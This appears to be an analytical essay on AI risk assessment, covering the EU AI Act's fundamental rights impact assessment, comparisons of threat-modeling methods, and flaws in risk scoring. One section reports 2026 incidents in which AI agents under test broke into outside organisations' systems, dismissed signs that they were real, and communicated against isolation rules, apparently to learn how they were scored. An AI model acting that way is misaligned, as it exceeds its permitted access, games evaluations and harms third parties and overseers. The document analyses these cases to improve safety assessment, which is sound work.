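Article 27 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require some organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use an AI system. They must name the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms those people could suffer, which a total in dollars doesn't show. "Harm" is the Act's word for an unacceptable outcome. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, equal treatment and access to social assistance.

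### Who has to do the assessment

The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 27 applies to deployers, and only for uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk. These include education, employment, policing, migration and public benefits. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty falls on:

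- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, for every use on the list except critical infrastructure;
- any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

The refund agent would not need an assessment because refunds aren't on the list. The sepsis warning and the insulin controller probably wouldn't either. As medical devices, they would count as high-risk under a separate provision that Article 27 doesn't cover.

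The deployer does the assessment before first using the system and updates it when something changes. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier assessment or one done by the provider. It then sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for approval or prohibit a system whose risks turn out to be large. Meta's ratings are stricter in this respect, since a high rating prevents deployment until safeguards reduce the risk.

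### The postponement and the draft template

As of December 2026, the duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation from the European Union (2026), took effect six days earlier and postponed the start to December 2, 2027. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready.

Some deployers will have more time. The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems on the market before December 2, 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2, 2030. According to the regulation's introductory notes, if one unit of a model was on the market before the 2027 date, later units of the same unchanged model get the same treatment. An agency that buys such a model in 2028 could therefore probably wait until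 August 2030 to assess it, and a bank that uses one for credit scoring might never have to. ECNL, a civil-society group that opposed the delay, warns in *AI Omnibus* that providers are likely to rush noncompliant systems onto the market.

The official template is still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission's AI Office developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Commission published the draft on November 16, 2026, and will take comments until January 15, 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, had asked for a public consultation and for guidance. The consultation is now under way, and an explanatory notice published with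 the draft provides guidance.

The July regulation also lets deployers refer to relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data, or copy them into the new assessment. This saves work, but an agency that fills in most of the form from a privacy analysis could easily miss a harm that has little to do with privacy, such as a late benefit payment.

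### What the provider has to document

Article 11 gives the provider a different job. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must write technical documentation that shows how the system complies with the Act. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the system's architecture, general logic and main design choices;
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected and labelled them;
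- the tests, their results and the measures of accuracy;
- cybersecurity measures, and changes to the system over its lifetime.

Smaller companies may give this information on a simplified form.

| | Technical documentation | Rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Provider | Deployer |
| Timing | Before the system goes on the market | Before the deployer first uses it |
| Starting point | The system's elements and how the provider developed them | The people affected and the harms they could suffer |
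| Main reader | National authorities | Market surveillance authority |

The Act therefore uses both directions and assigns each to a different party. The two roles partly overlap, because the provider must also look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Annex IV requires a description of that work. But the provider considers these risks for the system's general purpose, and a company that sells the same software to a hundred agencies is unlikely to know that one city has many seasonal workers who are paid by several employers.

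### Ranking applications for housing benefit

Suppose a city agency buys a system that ranks housing benefit applications by how likely each applicant is to qualify. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles individuals. This system does, so it isn't exempt even if it only orders the applications and staff make every decision.

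The agency's assessment could look like this.

| Required element | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system | The system scores each application from 0 to 100. Staff decide the top four fifths in order of score. A second team asks the lowest fifth for more documents before it decides |
| (b) How long and how often | Every working day for three years, with about 2,000 applications a month |
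| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their children, especially people with several employers, recent immigrants and people who need help with the form |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | Someone who is entitled to the benefit waits two extra months, falls behind on the rent and faces eviction; one group waits longer than others for no good reason |
| (e) Human oversight, following the provider's instructions | Caseworkers can move any application up the queue, and a supervisor checks 50 low-scoring applications each week |
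| (f) What happens if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Applicants can request a review within five days and an emergency payment. The head of benefits can switch the ranking off and return to first come, first served |

Elements (c) and (d) are the goal-driven part. They resemble the stakeholder losses in STPA, but here the law requires deployers to list them. For (d), the deployer must also consider what the provider has told it about the system. However, none of the six elements explicitly requires the deployer to identify the cause of a harm. An agency could complete all six and describe the eviction well without knowing why the system would give a low score to someone who qualifies.

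Article 27 doesn't prescribe a rating scale either. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) proposes a method for EU-funded researchers, though the note isn't official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Under this method, the housing agency can't use a low risk to applicants' privacy to offset a high risk that they lose their homes.

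### Tracing a delay to its cause

Before switching the system on, the agency could run it on 2,000 old applications whose outcomes it already knows. Suppose it finds this:

| | Applicants | In the slow queue | Of those, entitled to the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several employers | 200 | 100 (50%) | 80 (80%) |
| Everyone else | 1,800 | 300 (17%) | 150 (50%) |

People with several employers are three times as likely as others to end up in the slow queue, and the low score that puts them there is wrong more often. The agency can discover this without the provider's documentation, but only if it thinks to compare the two groups. Element (c) is meant to prompt that comparison.

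The cause may be that the provider trained the system on old decisions in which caseworkers refused anyone who hadn't sent a payslip from every employer. Or the agency's form may have space for only one employer, so the rest of the applicant's income is missing. The agency can test the second explanation by entering the same applications again with the income complete. If the scores rise, it needs a better form. The agency also chose to send a fifth of applicants to the slow queue, and sending a smaller share there would reduce mistaken delays.

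The agency needs the provider's help to test the explanation about the training data. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use, but several of the relevant items are required only under certain conditions.

| What the agency needs to know | Where it could find out |
|---|---|
| How accurate the system is for people with several employers | The instructions, which cover particular groups "when appropriate" |
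| Which past decisions the provider used for training | The instructions, again "when appropriate"; the technical documentation has more detail |
| Why one application got a low score | The instructions, if the system has a way to explain its output |
| How the system treats missing income | The technical documentation, if the provider recorded this as a design choice |
| What the system did with a particular application | The system's logs, which deployers must generally keep for at least six months if they control them |

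The Act doesn't entitle the agency to read the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. If a provider builds its system on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. However, Article 27 doesn't give deployers a similar right, so the agency would have to negotiate for the information and access it needs when it buys the system.

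A public body that enforces fundamental rights, such as an equality body, could also compare the agency's list of harms with the provider's account of the training data. Under the July regulation, it can ask the market surveillance authority for documents it needs, and the authority can get them from the provider or the deployer. But the body would probably make this comparison only after people had complained, and by then some of them might have lost their homes.

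### What is known from practice

There is little evidence yet on how well these assessments work. The AI Office asked deployers to volunteer by December 4, 2026, to try the draft template on one of their own systems, so the trial has no results yet. If too many apply, the office plans to choose a balanced mix of uses, countries, and types and sizes of deployer. Like the PHASE pilot with four students, the trial can show whether the form is confusing, but not whether it helps people find harms.

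The main European study so far, FRA (2025), looks at the people who would carry out these assessments. It consisted of interviews with developers, vendors and users of AI in education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits, as described in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026). FRA concludes that AI can profoundly affect fundamental rights, especially in decisions such as who receives benefits or asylum. Interviews are a good way to find out how people understand these risks, but they can't establish whether a written assessment would have prevented any particular harm.

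Other templates are already available. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the key elements of a model template. In October 2026, the data protection authority of Catalonia released free software that rates the risk to each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The Dutch government has had its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) since 2021. Its users discuss the purpose of an algorithm, then its data and workings, then how staff will use it, and only then the rights at stake. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data protection and rights assessments in 64 pages, also begins with the data and the AI system. This order may help users understand the system, but they may then mostly see harms that fit the parts they have already described,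 as with the hospital's attack trees.

One objection to Article 27 is that deployers will fill in forms without the means to find causes. Experience with privacy, security and compliance teams gives this some support. Kumar reports in *The FRIA is coming* that these teams can usually describe an AI model, its vendor, its intended use and the legal duties that apply, but are much less certain what the system can access once someone connects it to the organisation's e-mail, personnel files or legal documents. This is one consultant's impression and not a survey, but the gap matters because if the housing agency doesn't know that the ranking system can read the city's debt records, it won't consider debt as a reason for a low score.

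Defenders can reply that only the deployer knows who is affected. This is largely right in the housing example, because the provider has no list of the city's applicants and didn't design the form or the slow queue. The objection also overlooks that the deployer can find and fix the causes that are in its own procedures.

But an agency knows much less about people who gave up on the form and never applied than about the people in its files. Article 27 doesn't require a participatory process, though the Act's introductory notes suggest involving stakeholders and *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out such a process for deployers. Assessing each group separately can also hide problems. A disabled parent with three employers might do worse than the separate figures for disabled people, parents and people with several employers would suggest. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact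 Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) examine such overlapping disadvantages and argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies.

The agency's and the provider's knowledge is most useful when combined, and the agency has the best chance of combining it before signing the purchase contract. It could show the provider its list of harms, ask for accuracy figures for the groups listed, and insist on a trial with past applications. However, Article 27 requires the assessment only before first use, when the agency may already have paid for the system.

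## What each direction finds and misses

The housing agency starts from the people it could harm, but it can't explain a wrong score without the provider's account of the data and the design. Most of the other cases also combine the two directions, so calling an assessment goal-driven leaves much about it unspecified. The table compares the cases on four more specific questions.

| Case | Who chose the outcomes? | Is there an attacker? | How do assessors find causes? | What decision does it serve? |
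|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inventory | Nobody, beyond the general aims of information security | Yes | Check each element against STRIDE | Design requirements |
| Hospital attack trees | Two researchers | Yes | Sort the inventory's threats under three goals | Which risks to treat first |
| Hospital trees with safeguards | The same two researchers | Yes | Score the steps in those trees | Which safeguards to buy |
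| PHASE | The analysts, using interviews and published work | Not necessarily | Check each command for ways it could be unsafe | Safety requirements |
| Meta | The company | Yes for misuse; otherwise the AI itself | Describe scenarios with outside experts | Whether to develop or deploy |
| SaferAI | Researchers, with four security experts | Yes | Follow the stages of an attack | Safeguards and limits on risk |
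| AI Act | The deployer | Not necessarily | The law prescribes no method | How to use the system and handle complaints |

The people who would suffer the harm had little say in these risk assessments, except for the artists who helped shape the losses for the text-to-image tools.

### Most cases go both ways

The hospital's attack trees have goals at the top, but the paths below them run through largely the same parts that Nagaraja and Bahsi listed in their earlier inventory. An STPA analyst starts with losses, then goes through a control diagram one command at a time, much as a STRIDE analyst goes through elements. SaferAI's researchers measure harm in dollars but take the steps that lead to it from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Meta starts from the controls when it assesses loss of control.

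Even plain STRIDE includes trees. After matching an element with a category, the analyst can look up a ready-made tree of ways to carry out that kind of attack, as Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. The standard handbook has 12 of these trees, and some refer to others. For instance, the tree for tampering with a data flow refers to the one for spoofing.

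Combining the directions is sensible because it is hard to prevent an outcome without knowing its cause, or to rank a weakness without knowing its consequences. A second analysis adds less if it only rearranges the results of the first, so readers learn more from knowing whether the assessors listed outcomes and parts independently than from knowing which list came first.

### How much a checklist catches

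Most controlled studies of these methods are older than today's AI agents and involve ordinary software or cars, so they are evidence about the methods in general. In a study published in 2015, Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. The students worked in teams to apply STRIDE to an online newspaper publishing system. In the third year, the system already had controls on who could log in and what they could do.

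| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that teams found | 36% | 31% |

The hourly figures leave out the time teams spent writing up threats. Including it halves the first figure to 0.9. The students rarely reported incorrect threats, but they missed about two thirds of the real ones. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more. The team that missed the fewest threats (two) also reported the most incorrect ones (15). Students generally found the method easy or of normal difficulty, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

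These figures measure how well the students used the checklist, not how much of the danger it covers. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in STRIDE's trees. A team that thought of a real harm outside those trees would have got no credit for it, and the experts could have marked it as a mistake.

Two experiments compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe what a system does for its users and then how someone could abuse each function. In a 2009 experiment by Opdahl and Sindre, summarised by Scandariato and colleagues, 63 students tended to find more threats with attack trees. Opdahl and Sindre didn't check whether the threats were correct or relevant, so some of the extra ones may have been worthless. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* repeats the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces. They also tended to find more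 threats with attack trees, while misuse cases drew their attention to threats from earlier stages of development.

*A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites research of this kind as showing that attack trees allowed "better analysis". That claim is too strong for the 2009 experiment, which counted threats without assessing them. Both experiments compared attack trees with misuse cases, which start from what the system does, so neither tests attack trees against an inventory of components.

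### Starting with the most valuable assets

The closest thing to a direct test is a study from the car industry, *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), which compared ordinary STRIDE with a version called eSTRIDE. The eSTRIDE team first decides which assets matter most and whether each most needs to stay secret, unaltered or available. It then follows those assets through the diagram from source to destination and skips threats that would not affect the priorities. For example, the team can skip information disclosure for a software update that must arrive unaltered but needn't be secret.

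The researchers ran the comparison at two companies. Experienced staff at a truck and bus maker analysed a mobile app that updates a truck's control unit. Security novices at a smaller company that develops self-driving technology analysed a test rig. Each company had one team per method, and its two teams analysed the same system.

| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, eSTRIDE |
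|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Time taken | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

Starting with priorities changed which threats the teams found, but hardly changed how many they found per hour. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found every high-priority threat that the STRIDE team did, plus four more. According to Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), who first described the truck case, the STRIDE team could find no way to attack at those points and wrote comments such as "Repudiation is not a problem," so the checklist doesn't seem to have been its main obstacle. The STRIDE team also reported 15 threats with too little detail or other errors. For one of them, it wrote only that the phone could be hacked, while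 the eSTRIDE team described how someone might collect the data.

The eSTRIDE team missed six medium- and low-priority threats that the STRIDE team found. It skipped three because it followed the method and dismissed the other three as unrealistic. A team short of time might accept those omissions. At the self-driving company, however, the eSTRIDE team missed two of the six high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, so starting with priorities didn't guarantee finding everything important.

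With only four teams, differences between their members could explain much of the difference in results. The eSTRIDE team at the truck maker had an extra member and took 80 minutes longer, though at the other company the eSTRIDE team was faster. The researchers also rated the threats themselves and took only the unclear cases to company experts. Most importantly, both methods use data-flow diagrams and the six STRIDE categories, so the study supports setting priorities before going through the system's parts, but it can't show what a team would find by starting from the losses of people outside the company.

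### The same car, analysed in both directions

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares two methods that differ more. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the components and works upward from each possible failure to its effect on the whole system. One researcher applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. Another had already applied STPA to the same system, and the two analyses took about the same time.

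FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA 22, and together they identified 30 different hazards. The paper's diagram shows nine that only STPA found, but its hazard-by-hazard comparison lists 11. The counts differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.

Some of the hazards found by only one method fit the usual expectations. Only STPA found unnecessary automatic braking, which is a command given in the wrong circumstances. Only FMEA found a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had one of the two highest risk scores in that analysis. More surprisingly, only FMEA included an attacker posing as one of the car's sensors, although STPA can also cover deliberate causes. Neither method found a hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

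Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods deliver similar results, although STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals. Earlier comparisons favoured STPA more. One listed 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official analysis of a new air-traffic procedure. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had introduced STPA or helped develop it carried out those comparisons. Their own study had only one analyst per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The 30 hazards suggest that doing both analyses is worthwhile, though two people using the same method might also have found different hazards.

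### Studies of AI systems

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three threat-modeling methods on a small company's system that reads customers' e-mails and attachments and writes market reports, partly using language models. All three methods take account of AI and rely on data-flow diagrams. The researchers compared the threats they found with the nine applicable categories of the OWASP Top 10 for language models.

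Two of the methods found threats in four of the nine categories. The third found threats in only three, because it didn't include prompt injection. None of them turned up anything in the other five:

- weaknesses in the supply chain;
- improper handling of the model's output;
- excessive agency;
- leaks of the system's standing instructions;
- misinformation.

Several of these depend on what people or other programs do with a model's output, which is hard to see when the analyst treats the model as one box in a diagram. Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results but didn't apply the methods themselves. They also rated all three methods lowest for threats that involve people's behaviour, but valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoned data and leaks. One said the team wouldn't have noticed leaks through cloud services on its own. So the inventories were useful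 to this company even though they covered less than half of the list.

The OWASP list is also a checklist, so the study would not reveal a harm missing from both the list and the methods. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses a more independent standard. It compares two threat modelling tools, one of which uses a language model, on two applications that programmers deliberately made vulnerable. This better tests whether a tool finds real flaws, but the known vulnerabilities would probably not include a loss like the split refund claim, where the software has no flaw in the usual sense.

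No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the two directions on an AI system using independent teams, some starting from parts and others from outcomes. Before then, the PHASE researchers compared STPA with a component-based method on text-to-image models. Nagaraja and Bahsi assessed one hospital assistant both ways, but they based the second analysis on the first. Claims that one direction is better for AI therefore rest mostly on reasoning, individual cases and studies of other technology.

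### What an inventory leaves out

An inventory tends to miss harm that arises between parts that each work correctly, such as the refund agent's split claim or the calendar agent's e-mail about a private medical appointment. Some versions of STRIDE are meant to address this. Tuma and Scandariato (2018) compared a version that examines each component in isolation with one that examines pairs of interacting components. Examining pairs might help with the planted delivery note, which passes from the database to the agent. It would help less with the split claim, because the agent and the refund tool interact correctly each time and only the total is wrong.

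People are also easy to overlook. Analysts using STRIDE ask only two questions about a person, whether someone could impersonate her and whether she could deny what she did. Both questions concern her more as a possible source of trouble than as someone the system could hurt. A person who never uses the system, such as the child of a housing benefit applicant, isn't in the diagram.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Sulaman and colleagues describe a 2007 comparison in which Stålhane and Sindre found FMEA better for failures in a system's inner workings, and misuse cases better for failures in how users interact with it. The students in the STRIDE study showed a milder version of the same tendency. They wrote more accurate security requirements after the analysis than before, but some of these concerned data stores instead of the information that needed protecting.

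### What a goal-driven analysis leaves out

A goal-driven analysis misses every outcome that nobody named, such as strangers reading the complaints in the shop's chat log. A better tree wouldn't help, because the root of each tree has to be a named outcome.

Even when someone has named the outcome, the analysis misses every path that nobody imagined. This gap can be harder to notice than one in an inventory, because a tree with a missing branch looks finished, while a reviewer can see that the chat log's row is empty and ask why. If the missing branch is the easiest way to reach the goal, the calculated likelihood will be too low.

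Sometimes the omission is deliberate, as when the eSTRIDE team skipped three threats at the truck maker. Skipping threats saves time if the priorities are right. But if the shop's managers had ranked secrecy low, the same rule would have made the team skip the chat log.

A full inventory can mislead too, since a table with something in every row can hide poor answers.

### The break-ins during tests in 2026

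In the summer of 2026, AI agents that their developers were testing broke into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models. In August, Meta disclosed one by Muse Spark 1.1.

Anthropic (2026) reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. In OpenAI's case, the independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although the test should have kept them apart. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

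An assessor who inventoried such a test beforehand would have drawn the agents, their tools, the simulated targets, the scoring program and a trust boundary around them all. She would probably have written, under elevation of privilege, that an agent could gain access beyond the test environment, and an engineer could then have checked the boundary.

Whether this would have revealed the misconfiguration depends on where she got the diagram. A diagram copied from the design documents would have shown no connection to the internet, so she would have had no arrow to examine. Such a diagram would also omit messages between agents that the designers meant to isolate. A diagram based on an inventory of the running system would have been more likely to reveal the misconfiguration. But it would still have left out the outside company, and nothing in STRIDE would have prompted the assessor to ask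 what the test could do to that company.

A goal-driven assessment could have started with exactly that question, if someone had named "our test harms an outside company" as an unacceptable outcome. Three things then have to happen together:

- an agent can reach a real system;
- the agent goes ahead and breaks in;
- nobody stops it in time.

The tree suggests checking the network before every run, telling agents what to do when a target might be real, and giving someone a way to stop the test. But an assessor who used only outside attackers' goals, as in the hospital trees, might never have drawn this tree, because no outsider was attacking the test.

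STPA suits the Anthropic incidents better. The command "start the test" is safe only when the environment is closed, and testers who wrongly believe it is closed will give the command anyway. The models were also wrong about their surroundings, much like the spacecraft lander's computer. An STPA analyst would have asked what feedback could correct either mistake. For OpenAI's test, she would also have had to consider that agents might look for the scoring method, a possibility she could easily miss if she assumed they would only attempt the assigned task.

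This analysis is much easier to write after the event. Meta's April framework mentioned an AI escaping containment, though not a break-in during a test, which is some evidence that people could have named the outcome earlier. Assessors could also have named many other outcomes that never happened, and a list of them all would have been as hard to act on as an unranked inventory. A fairer test would give two teams the plans for an evaluation whose failure they haven't heard about, have one start from the parts and the other from the outcomes, and compare their lists with what went wrong.

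## Why assessments of different deployments are hard to compare

Two teams that analyse the same evaluation can compare their lists line by line, but most people who read risk assessments want to compare different systems. A hospital wants to know whether a rival assistant would be safer than its own, and a regulator with few inspectors has to decide whether to inspect the hospital or the housing agency. Each may have scores for both systems, perhaps even on the same scale, and still be unable to tell which is riskier.

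### Three kinds of comparison

Someone who asks which of two systems is riskier may have any of three comparisons in mind.

| Comparison | Example | How far the methods support it |
|---|---|---|
| Two designs of one system | The hospital assistant with and without guardrails on its prompts | Well, if the same people use the same outcomes and assumptions for both |
| One model in two deployments | The same language model answering patients and issuing refunds | Partly, because tests of the model carry over but most of the rest doesn't |
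| Two unrelated systems | The hospital assistant and the housing benefit ranking | Only if both assessments count harm in the same unit |

The two designs in Nagaraja and Bahsi's scored trees differ only in their safeguards, so many errors affect both equally. If the score they borrowed for a stolen login is too high, it is too high in both. An error about a safeguard does distort the comparison, for example if Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that a filter makes an attack complex but attackers easily get past it.

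A model's test results carry over from one deployment to another, but their consequences depend on the deployment. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an injected instruction, which may do little damage if the agent runs in a closed environment with few tools. If the agent can reach many files and stored passwords, the same instruction could make it send out private data or change other systems. The easiest attack may also differ between deployments. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that better protection for prompts could make model poisoning or session hijacking the main route to misdiagnosis.

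Nagaraja and Bahsi call their scored method "domain-agnostic" because other people can substitute their own goals and components, but the resulting scores are hard to compare across unrelated systems. Suppose the shop used the method for its refund agent. Anyone can plant an instruction in a delivery note over the internet, and if the shop lets people order without an account, the attacker needs no privileges. With one high impact, the attack would score 7.5, like most of the hospital's branches, so an undeserved refund would look as serious as harmful medical advice.

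STPA and the AI Act's assessments produce no overall score, so a reader can compare only the harms and safeguards they list. Of the methods in the seven cases, only SaferAI's damage models use a unit (dollars a year) that would also apply to an unrelated system.

### Which outcomes, and how many

Each organisation chooses which outcomes to assess. Suppose two hospitals use the same assistant. One assesses only harm to treatment, while the other also assesses leaked records and lost access. The second hospital will report more risks and a higher total because it assessed more outcomes, and a reader who compares the totals will think that hospital is more dangerous.

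Likelihood ratings also depend on how an assessor divides outcomes. In an invented example, a hospital lists harmful medication advice as one risk, then splits it into three. Each of the three is less common than the whole, so its likelihood rating is one level lower.

| | As one risk | As three risks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medication advice | 4 × 4 = 16 | Wrong drug: 3 × 4 = 12; wrong dose: 3 × 4 = 12; missed allergy: 3 × 4 = 12 |
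| Leaked records | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Total | 31 | 51 |
| Top of the list | Medication | Leaked records |

The total has risen by two thirds, yet medication no longer ranks first. On the NPSA's bands, medication has also gone from one extreme risk to three high ones, although nothing in the hospital has changed. Counting events would avoid this, because twelve incidents a year still add up to twelve if the hospital records them in three groups of four.

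Nagaraja and Bahsi had good reason to split interference with treatment into four risks, since a misdiagnosis and an unauthorised scan need different safeguards. Their four scores add up to 57. If they had scored the goal as a single risk, using the highest likelihood and the highest impact of the four, the total would have been 20.

### Where the system ends

Two assessments of the same product can also cover different parts of it. The Frontier Model Forum divides an agent into the model, the guardrails around it, the outside tools, and the harness, which is the software that manages planning, memory and tool use. Different companies often control these parts. A developer may assess only the model, and a hospital only its own logins and tools. Each may do this well, but the developer's low score and the hospital's high one measure different things. Both may also leave out the harness because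 each thinks the other is responsible for assessing it.

An assessment that covers less of a system usually finds fewer threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2025 inventory, for example, leaves out the poisoned training data that their later attack trees include. Their CVSS scores also exclude damage to the hospital's other systems, so a rival assistant could get a worse score for the same weakness if its assessors counted that damage.

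### Whose loss the score measures

A score of 4 for impact can mean a serious loss for the company and none for its customers, or the reverse. Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* and match the ten OWASP risks for language models to three groups: developers who fine-tune a model, developers who build on another company's model, and end users. In their table, theft of the model concerns only the developers who fine-tune it, and overreliance on its answers concerns only end users. They leave the columns for likelihood, impact and overall rating blank for readers to fill in for their own systems.

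They complete the sheet for only one group, the developers of an imaginary university's assistant, which answers questions from students and staff. Using OWASP's rating method, they score eight likelihood factors and eight impact factors from 0 to 9 and average each set. For prompt injection, the likelihood is 6.75, which counts as high. The impact scores are:

| Technical impact | Score | Business impact | Score |
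|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | 5 | Financial damage | 7 |
| Loss of integrity | 0 | Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Loss of availability | 0 | Breach of rules | 5 |
| Difficulty of tracing the attacker | 7 | Violation of privacy | 7 |
| Average | 3 | Average | 6 |

The final impact is 4.5, or medium, and the overall risk is high.

Pankajakshan and colleagues don't score the other groups, but their sheet shows how much the result could vary between them. A students' union that cared only about its members' privacy would score the impact as 7, which OWASP classes as high, and the overall risk would become critical. A lecturer who only needs the assistant to be accurate and available would score the impact as 0. She would worry more about poisoned training data, which scores 7 for loss of integrity, although the university ranks it below prompt injection. The score of 4.5 averages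 large losses with no loss at all, so it doesn't describe the impact on either the students or the lecturer.

### The same flaw, scored by different people

Assessors disagree even when they rate the same outcome for the same system on the same scale. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four software weaknesses each, and examined three of the metrics.

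| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the attacker exploit a flaw in Google Chrome over the network or locally? | Network about 70%, local about 30% |
| And a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, which a malicious PDF triggers? | Local about 60%, network about 40% |
| Does an attack hidden in a web page need a user to do something? | Yes 58% |
| Does the attack cross into another security domain? | No about 60%, yes about 40%, for each of five flaws |

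One participant wrote about the last question, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, mixed in with two new ones. Of these people, 68% changed their severity rating for at least one of the repeated weaknesses. The share who changed their rating for a given weakness ranged from about 35% to 55%. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the participants had never read them.

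Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that experts had described as troublesome, so their figures probably overstate disagreement about CVSS in general. But the weaknesses participants scored were common ones, and the researchers avoided the metrics that depend most on context, such as attack complexity, privileges and impact. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge impact, but only three times that they lacked it for user interaction. People assessing an AI agent that nobody has built yet have even less context.

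Disagreements of this size matter in the hospital's trees. An assessor who thinks prompt injection needs no help from a user arrives at a score of 7.5, while one who thinks it does arrives at 6.5. Protecting users' devices lowered the score by the same amount. If the assessors disagree about whether the attack is local, their scores are 7.5 and 6.2. A hospital comparing a rival product that scored 6.5 therefore can't tell whether the product has better safeguards or was scored by an assessor with a different opinion.

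A single assessment can also be inconsistent. Pankajakshan and colleagues describe the data that prompt injection would expose as "minimal non-sensitive" in one table and "extensive critical data" in the next.

### Multiplying ranks

The numbers on a 1 to 5 scale are ranks. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying two scores gives a number without a clear meaning. A risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, has much the same problem even without multiplication.

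*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency class. The first machine gets a medium rating because a one-ounce spill has negligible severity, while the second gets a high one. But the first leaks 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix ranks them in the wrong order because its top frequency class covers everything from once a week to five times an hour.

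*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. The hospital assistant probably fits that pattern, since it is likely to get visiting hours wrong far more often than it recommends a fatal dose.

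The ranking of risks can also depend on how an organisation numbers the levels. On the hospital's scales, an unlikely attack with moderate harm scores 2 × 3 = 6, and a rare attack with catastrophic harm scores 1 × 5 = 5. Some organisations number the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead. The first attack then scores 2 × 4 = 8 and the second 1 × 16 = 16, which reverses their order. Two hospitals with identical systems could therefore put different risks first only because they number the levels differently.

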